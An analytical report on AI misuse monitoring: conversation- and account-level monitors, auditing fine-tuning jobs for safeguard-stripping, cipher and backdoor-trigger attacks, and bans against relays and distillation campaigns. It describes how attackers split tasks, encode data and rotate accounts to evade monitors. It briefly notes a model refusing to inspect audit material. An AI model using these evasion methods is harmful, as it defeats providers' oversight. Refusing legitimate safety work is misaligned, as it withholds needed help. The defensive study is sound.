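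In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how much it helps a monitor to read all the earlier steps in a conversation. They built about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. Others are harmless conversations for comparison, or contain a malicious instruction that a third party planted in something the agent reads. They then tested 17 monitor set-ups, most of which asked a language model to rate how suspicious each step was on a scale from 1 to 10.

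With the false positive rate capped at 10%, a monitor that saw one message at a time detected 78.4% of the split tasks, while one that saw the whole conversation so far detected 95.6%. The monitor with more context therefore detected most of the tasks that the first one missed.

But a false positive rate of 10% is far too high for a large service. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, the better monitor would flag about 96 of them along with up to 990 harmless ones, for a precision of about 9%, compared with about 7% for the single-message monitor. Reading the whole conversation catches more harmful conversations but does little to reduce the number of harmless ones flagged.

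Monitoring a whole account also takes more computation. A monitor that rereads the conversation after each of 70 messages processes 2,485 messages in total, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

Pramod and colleagues also checked the timing of the monitors' flags. They gave credit only for a first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. The whole-conversation monitor's first flag fell in that window in just 16.6% of the split tasks, and the best set-up's in 49.5%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. However, the whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful step, which is hardly a failure for a provider that wants to stop the customer.

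On most models, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent declined the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider trying to work out what a customer wants might disagree, since a refused request is still evidence about the person who sent it.

Google's Gemma 4 wrote all the agents' messages and was also the monitor that produced these detection rates. Tests with other models guard against the possibility that Gemma recognises its own writing. But the artificial users did not adapt to the monitor, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good results don't show how it would perform against people trying to defeat it.

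### Monitors that follow a customer over time

Customers can start a new conversation whenever they like, so a monitor also needs a way to connect their conversations. It usually can't reread them all. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that uses a classifier to score every request and keeps a list of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones. A language model then reads the list and decides whether the user is harmful.

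The test used simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests each. The harmful users were working towards answers to dangerous questions that well-protected models refuse. The harmless users' requests came from questions on related subjects that the same models answer, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart than if the subjects were unrelated.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With the larger of two language models, the list raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller one, which was specially trained on such requests, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The list evidently helps more when the model reading it can infer how the requests are related. Using the list requires only a little storage and one additional model call.

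When harmful users mixed in many harmless requests, the monitor could catch them only with a considerably higher false positive rate. A monitor that simply counts suspicious requests will also tend to flag the busiest customers, even honest ones. If 2% of honest customers' requests happen to look suspicious, a customer who has sent 400 requests will have about eight that do, while one who has sent ten will probably have none.

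Real violators may produce this mixture without trying to. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

### Monitors that compare accounts

The list of suspicious requests works only if the provider knows which requests come from the same person. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to catch customers who spread one task over several accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together and checks whether they belong to one harmful campaign.

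To test account-wide monitoring, researchers hid 50 hacking campaigns among harmless conversations and compared the results with those of a standard monitor, which judged each conversation separately. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
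| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Comparing accounts helped at every setting. The monitor rarely needed the slower group review, so it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But the task became harder as the share of harmful conversations fell, and on a real service that share is probably much lower than 1%. Even at the most cautious setting in the table, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly block 14,700 of them.

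Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which they tried to manipulate it, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. It also caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because people who try repeatedly tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after switching accounts. But Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

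Monitoring works only if the parts of a campaign resemble one another. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that when a provider cannot reliably link a customer's identities, none of the ten policies they tested could stop tasks split across those identities while keeping wrongful blocks within set limits. The provider therefore needs outside evidence, such as dependable identity checks.

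All these tests also leave out the hardest question about purpose. In the hacking test, for example, the rules forbade every exercise in breaking into a system and allowed ordinary software work, so the monitor had to recognise that a set of requests amounted to hacking, but not determine whether the system's owner had agreed to it.

### Security testers who were spies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, and investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

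The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked like legitimate, routine security work when judged alone. A filter that examined one task together with the operators' explanation would also have found a plausible reason for the work.

The activity as a whole looked much stranger than the single requests. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, pursued several targets at once and at times performed several operations a second. This sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but by then the cover story had given the group enough time to launch its campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

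Speed and persistence are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove a crime. A real security firm might run automated tests for several clients at once. The decisive fact was whether the targets had agreed to a test, and they could confirm that far more reliably than anyone could infer it from the account's history.

Anthropic's 2025 threat report describes an earlier case in which the same excuse worked. An extortionist gave Claude Code standing instructions that included a claim to be an authorised security tester. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services.

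### A buyer who explained the scheme to the boss

In another case from the September 2026 report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, oxygen systems for aircrew and several thousand space-grade solar-cell wafers.

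Claude helped the buyer find intermediaries and write to suppliers in English, Chinese and Russian. The emails presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation, and the buyer claimed the sensors were for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic remarks that requests like these "seem individually mundane". Checked alone by a filter, one of them would have looked like a company's request for a price.

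The account also contained briefings for the buyer's director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Reading the briefings alongside the emails showed that the emails were misleading. Account monitoring can therefore work even when every message to a supplier is harmless, if the customer uses the same service for the cover story and for candid internal documents. Many people do, because an AI assistant is more convenient when it has all the paperwork.

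Even so, Anthropic couldn't identify the final customer for some of the orders. It didn't need to, because the buyer's location in Russia was grounds for a ban, as the toxin researchers' locations had been.

### Dating apps that looked like companion apps

The dating-app network left a different kind of evidence. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or up to 94 messages per person on average. Users got a limited number of messages and matches and paid for more. The China-based studio behind the apps had recruited about one real person for every three AI personas, who could appear on a video call if a user became suspicious.

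No single exchange revealed the network, but a monitor with access to the whole account could have seen thousands of personas with the same instructions to hide that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. That pattern is much stronger evidence than any one conversation, although an honest companion service might produce it too.

The difference was in what the apps told their users, which did not appear in the conversations. An investigator could find it by comparing the apps' advertising, which promised human matches, with the instructions given to Claude, which created artificial ones. App stores also had trouble seeing how the apps really worked, because the apps were designed to show a different interface during store review, much like a cloaked website.

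The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so its programming work may have supplied evidence that the chats lacked. Anthropic doesn't report which clue first led it to the network. It says broader checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts, because most were connected to reseller relays. A provider can therefore sometimes remove a fraudulent customer for how it obtained access, without noticing the fraud.

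### What 832 banned accounts can tell us

Individual cases don't show which signs are generally worth looking for. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample doesn't cover every account Anthropic banned for this reason.

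Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the apparent threat posed by the customer, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The three parts are added rather than multiplied, so an account can receive a substantial score even when one part is zero. For instance, an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a dangerous program could score highly without intending any harm. The score is therefore a better measure of how much attention a case deserves than of the customer's motives.

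Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in risk. The number of methods a customer used was about as weak a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 methods, no more than several low-risk customers did.

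Using Claude to move between computers inside a network the attacker had already broken into was a better warning sign. Only 54 customers did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This makes sense, because asking for help with a break-in in progress reveals more about a person's purpose than asking for a piece of code. Anthropic has since extended its detection to more of the behaviour associated with high scores.

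The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards more dangerous uses but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection alone could produce the whole increase. For example, 1,000 low-risk violators and 1,000 higher-risk ones might be active in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the higher-risk group in the first half, 33% of the banned accounts are higher risk. If it catches 200 and 250 in the second half, the share is 56%, even though the customers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues also found that customers were asking for more help with live operations, which supports their interpretation, but that evidence comes from the same banned accounts.

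The weak link between skill and risk (0.28) needs similar caution, because the study includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If the most skilled and dangerous customers are also the best at avoiding detection, they are missing from the data, and the true link could be stronger. The study is therefore most useful for recognising customers like those already banned.

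### What account monitoring cannot see

Some customers leave too little history to analyse. In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues give the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel that January. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A monitor that flagged everyone who asked a few such questions would mostly flag people planning a celebration.

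In other cases, the harm occurs after the customer has finished using the model. One consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which could stop further development with Claude. But the platform runs on local computers with its own AI models, so the ban could not stop the surveillance.

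Customers also divide their work among providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for the personas, a different company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. Each provider saw only its own part, and a company that edits portraits has little reason to suspect dating fraud.

Providers can partly make up for this by sharing information. OpenAI told Anthropic about a customer who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier enforcement there. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing batches of 50 political posts about Kenya, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. The customer used the same template to advertise shops, so the format alone would not have identified the political campaign. Such tips depend on at least one company noticing something first.

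Zero data retention removes the request history that account monitoring needs. A filter can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider may later know only that an account triggered the filter twelve times in a month, not whether the twelve requests were parts of one project.

In one of Anthropic's biology cases, from May 2026, its filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, where they referred explicitly to their academic customers and the trouble that the safety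 filters caused them.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days. The scientists also kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers had another company's model answer biology questions that Claude would refuse, which left each provider with an even smaller part of the record.

Anthropic now considers at least basic data retention necessary to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. Most customers with zero data retention presumably want it for ordinary confidentiality reasons. Nobody can reliably count how many use it to hide a forbidden project, because that would require records the arrangement prevents providers from keeping.

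## Can a provider detect a harmful purpose in a fine-tuning job?

A customer who fine-tunes a model gives the provider more to examine than one who only sends requests. The provider receives the whole training file, trains the model itself and runs the result on its own machines. Automated auditors can use this evidence to catch some customers who train a model to ignore its safeguards, but in one of the most thorough published tests, over 40% of such cases went undetected. Auditors also mostly judge whether the model has become unsafe, and an unsafe model doesn't prove that the customer meant harm.

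### The file, the model and its later use

Besides reading the training file, a provider can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions. If the original refuses to write a phishing email and the fine-tuned model writes it, the training has weakened a safeguard. Later, the provider can monitor the customer's requests to the fine-tuned model with the same kinds of filters it uses for other customers.

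Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a version covering GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes automatic checks of the training file and the finished model. To check the model, Microsoft simulates a conversation with it and looks for harmful answers. Customers can't change the thresholds. Both checks cover only violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so they aren't designed to catch a model trained for fraud or malware. Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. This protects confidential data but leaves investigators little evidence to review if they later suspect the customer.

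### How harmless examples can produce an unsafe model

Pointwise screening judges each training example on its own. Suppose a screen gives example *x* a score *s*(*x*) of 1 if it breaks the usage policy and 0 if it doesn't, and rejects a file of *n* examples when

*s*(*x*₁) + *s*(*x*₂) + … + *s*(*x*ₙ) > *T*.

If every example scores 0, the total is 0 and the file passes, whatever its length and whatever the threshold *T*. But the model learns what the examples have in common during training, and a pattern that runs through a thousand examples may not be visible in any one of them.

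*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that this weakness exists in practice. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, using only examples that complied with the usage policies when judged alone. OpenAI's screen allowed the training. The resulting models correctly answered 60 of 61 forbidden multiple-choice questions about explosives and all 39 about copyright theft.

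The team also built a stricter defence for the finished models, in which another model checked each exchange, first for policy violations and then for anything suspicious. Between 82% and 100% of the fine-tuned models' correct answers still passed both checks. The same checks blocked between 66% and 77% of exchanges with models trained on an older kind of disguised data, which hides harmful text in a code. The checks were therefore reasonably good at detecting odd text, but the newer data contained very little of it. Davies and colleagues conclude that a defender who relies only on pointwise monitors "demonstrably cannot win".

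The experiment's choice between four options conveys at most two bits of information, far less than a page of instructions would. Davies and colleagues expect the result to extend to longer answers but did not test this. They also don't consider their method the most practical way to misuse a model.

Examining the examples together could help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the file. A file of 1,000 examples contains about 500,000 pairs. Google Cloud has allowed up to 10 million text examples for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash, or about 50 trillion pairs, and a pattern that reveals the customer's purpose may involve far more than two examples. An auditor therefore needs some idea of what to look for.

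### An AI agent that audits the whole job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, October 2025) gives this task to an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file from another model, and query both the original and fine-tuned models. It can also write and run code, and run a standard safety test of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or adapted to the trick it suspects. The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

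The test set contained eight adversarial jobs, which reproduced attacks from earlier research, and five benign ones. All 13 models were made with OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got past its defences. Some of the adversarial jobs used encoded data, some produced a model that misbehaved only after a secret trigger, and one hid a small amount of adversarial data in a large harmless file. The benign jobs included general question-and-answer data, protein research, and text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data.

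For each combination of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, which made 160 audits of adversarial jobs and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of adversarial job audits in which the agent flagged the job, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | Detection rate at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test alone | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file alone | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
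| File and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| File, questions and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| File, questions, adapted test, summary and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard safety test did poorly because many of the unsafe models still refused ordinary harmful requests. They misbehaved only when a request took the form they had been trained to recognise. The training file contains clues to that form. In one audit, the agent worked out a code from three examples, used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question, and decoded the fine-tuned model's answer. The original model didn't understand the question.

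With the full set of tools, the agent detected every kind of attack at least some of the time. It did worst on a job whose training data contained no readable hint of the attack.

### What a 1% false positive rate means here

When Egler and colleagues flagged every job that scored 9 or more, the agent with the full set of tools caught 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and wrongly flagged one of the 100 benign audits, a false positive rate of 1%. Raising the threshold to avoid that one mistake reduced the number of adversarial audits caught to 10.

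This sensitivity probably also explains why adding the file summary appears to cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2%, yet raises it slightly at a false positive rate of 5%. The summary probably led the agent to give one or two benign audits a very high score, so the threshold had to rise above almost all the other scores. It is unlikely to have made the agent so much worse at recognising attacks.

The true false positive rate could easily be higher than 1%. Even if the 100 audits were independent, a true rate of 3% would produce at most one false positive about a fifth of the time. But they were repeated audits of only five jobs, and Egler and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same audits they reported results on. A provider with thousands of customers would see much more varied honest jobs. If violators were rare, most of the jobs it flagged might be honest.

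Pooling several audits made the scores more reliable. Egler and colleagues had a second agent read ten audits of the same job, investigate further and give a final score. When the agents could only read the training file and question both models, this method detected 49.4% of the adversarial cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for one audit with the same tools. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, and the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would therefore add roughly a tenth to the price, which seems affordable for a provider that takes the risk seriously.

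The choice of model also mattered. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. The team did not use Anthropic's stronger Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to process some of the material it would have had to inspect. Today's models are much more capable than these, so a new version of the auditor would probably do better if its safeguards allowed it to inspect the material.

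Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade their detector. Their own attempts to distract the agent with misleading training data failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

A customer who fails an audit may also try again. If each attempt independently had a 56.2% chance of being detected, a customer who tried three times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one job through. Retrying can be cheap, since Microsoft doesn't charge for the training run when the finished model fails its safety check. A provider could suspend customers after the first failure, but each false positive would then suspend an honest customer rather than just block one job.

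### Monitors for encoded requests

Detection has improved most for data disguised by encoding. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., August 2025) tests monitors for customers who teach a model a code and then use it to ask forbidden questions. The best monitor is a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's newer filters. It reads the fine-tuned model's activations when the customer sends a request, rather than the training file. The request may look meaningless or innocent to an outside filter, but the model has to decode it to answer.

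The team fine-tuned separate copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on several harmless datasets and seven codes. They trained the probe on activations from some of these models, including four of the coded ones, and tested it on the other three codes. It detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in these unseen codes. OpenAI's moderation filter, which reads only the text, detected at most 0.2%. A Claude model told to watch for codes detected all the harmful requests in two of the unseen codes but only 80.7% in the third.

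The probe needed varied training data. When trained only on plain text, it did not work well on codes. Adding a single family of codes improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. Two of the three unseen codes belonged to families already in the probe's training data. The third came from a new family but was fairly simple, so a much more complicated code would be a harder test.

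Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against people who adapt to it, or against the kind of data that Davies and colleagues used. They also left harmless coded requests out of the benchmark, so the results don't fully establish whether the probe detects harm or partly just detects the use of a code. Honest customers rarely need secret codes, but some train models on unusual notation that a probe could misclassify as a code.

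### Newer disguises and cheaper audits in 2026

*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of five disguised datasets, while stronger AI auditors reliably flagged three older kinds but almost never the newest. The agent built by Egler and colleagues might have done better, because it could query the fine-tuned model as well as read the training data, which was all those auditors could do.

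Comparing models now takes fairly little computing time. *Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) looks for poisoning, which is training data planted to change how a model handles a particular task. It compares the fine-tuned model's output with the original's, shortlists the tasks that may be affected, and examines those more closely. With three tasks on the shortlist, an audit takes about 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor.

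That figure assumes that the auditor has already stored the original model's output. A provider can easily do this, because many customers fine-tune the same model and the provider can reuse the output for all of them.

*Localize-and-Detect* also shows that output quality is a poor clue to poisoning. On a verse-writing task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the quality score by 0.81 to 0.89 points. Each poisoned model scored within 0.10 points of a clean model with matching fine-tuning, so a customer reading the verse would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

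### Customers who weaken safeguards by accident

The 2023 study *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* found that customers can also weaken a model's safeguards through fine-tuning without meaning to. Doing so deliberately to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo took only ten training examples and less than $0.20, according to a policy brief on the study from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

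The way fine-tuning works makes such accidents possible. Training adjusts the model's parameters, *θ*, to make the customer's desired answers more likely. In its basic form, it minimises

−[log *p*_θ(*y*₁ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*_θ(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ)],

where *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*. Every term concerns one of the customer's own examples. If none of them shows the model refusing a dangerous request, nothing in the formula rewards it for continuing to refuse, and changes that improve the customer's answers may weaken its refusals as a side effect.

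The auditing study did not have a clear line between adversarial and benign jobs. The Kashmiri model, which came from a benign job, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither very helpful nor very coherent. Another benign job used insecure code written for teaching, which someone could also use to obtain working exploits. The auditing agent gave the protein job high scores because it interpreted the data as teaching false medical information. Egler and colleagues consider some of the high scores for benign jobs justified, and add that a strong enough auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave.

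Some of the warnings the study counts as false positives were therefore correct about the model, and would be mistakes only if the provider treated them as evidence about the customer. It makes sense for a provider to refuse to deploy an unsafe model whatever the customer intended, but to ask for better evidence before banning anyone. The provider can also add its own examples of refusals to the training data, which may protect the safeguards without requiring it to judge intent.

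OpenAI suggests that customers use the list of failed safety categories to decide what to improve before they retrain, but some find the results confusing. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training files as unsafe without a clear explanation. In another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's tests although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. These are anecdotes, and outsiders can't check the files, but they suggest that honest customers sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their data.

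Larkfield is the opposite case, with a harmful purpose but a harmless model, so an auditor could correctly give the model a risk score of 0.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. It closed the platform to new users on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active existing customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

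*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reason OpenAI gave developers by email. OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so an unsafe model that has already passed OpenAI's tests could remain in use after January. Monitoring its requests will be the main way to catch it. The models that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning, in which customers supply example answers, date from April 2025. A customer who disguises their intent and fine-tunes one of these gets a much less capable model than OpenAI's current ones, which limits the harm it can do.

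Other large providers still offer fine-tuning, and some are expanding it. In May 2026, Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 as a "gated" release, which usually means customers must apply for access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini models in its web console from 15 September. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku. Google Cloud's overview of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini gives limits on file size and the number of examples but doesn't mention safety screening. Google may still screen jobs without publishing how.

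In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program or another model that scores the answers the model tries out, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. This changes what a provider has to check, because there are no example answers to screen for harm and the grader's effect may become clear only after training. Egler and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to this newer method.

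Customers can also fine-tune open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In February 2026, AWS began offering reinforcement fine-tuning for several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen. Thinking Machines Lab, where Schulman worked when the auditing study appeared, sells a similar service called Tinker. It handles the computing while customers control the training, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in July 2026, applies to the company's own models, including modified versions, whether customers download them or use them through Tinker.

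On a hosted service, the provider can inspect the training data and the finished model. A customer who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on private hardware doesn't have to show either to anyone.

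## Do bans and identity checks keep disguised customers out?

When a provider catches a disguised customer, it usually closes the account. If it only suspects one, it may ask for proof of identity first. Both measures can discourage people with little money or patience, but judging by the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in 2026, they have done much less against organisations that can replace thousands of accounts.

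### Who is behind the account?

Larkfield signed up under its own name, so banning its account would at least block Larkfield. But the users of a reseller relay don't appear in the provider's records. Relays have multiplied partly because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The relays open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access to people Anthropic would turn away.

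A customer used Claude Opus 5 through a relay to draft a grant application for virus research. Anthropic found that the same relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Such an account history combines the work of unrelated people, so a monitor may mistake it for the work of one very unusual customer or miss a single suspicious project among the rest.

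Thieves can also use an honest customer's account by stealing its API key, a secret code that the customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to charge. Extortionists whom Anthropic suspects of links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole API keys for AI services during several break-ins. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner could have passed any identity check. Once somebody notices such a theft, the provider can stop the thief by cancelling the key, without punishing the victim with a ban.

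Some users don't know which provider's model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The user had no reason to disguise anything from Anthropic, because they thought they were using Kimi.

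Those requests average about six per account per day, fewer than many ordinary customers send. The accounts may also have carried other traffic.

### From 24,000 accounts to 151 million exchanges

The best record of how disguised customers respond to bans comes from cases of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals covertly distilling Claude. The requests usually look harmless. In one typical prompt, the customer asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

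Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One relay ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

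In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters exploited most.

Anthropic later disclosed larger campaigns. In a June letter, it told US senators that the Qwen laboratory of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, had used 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, and gave totals for four other companies.

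| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Approximate average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the later average is roughly two and a half times as high. The periods overlap, so the two totals can't be added. The traffic probably grew, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba by September.

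Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. That rate is much easier to notice than six exchanges a day, but banning the first pool still did not stop the campaign.

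A company can also get Claude's answers without an account. Some relays save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. Anthropic also says MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations, because the relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and not to MiniMax's.

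### How far to trust these figures

The accused companies have said little in public about the accounts. Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

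In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, and that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. Some independent researchers also thought the accusation about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

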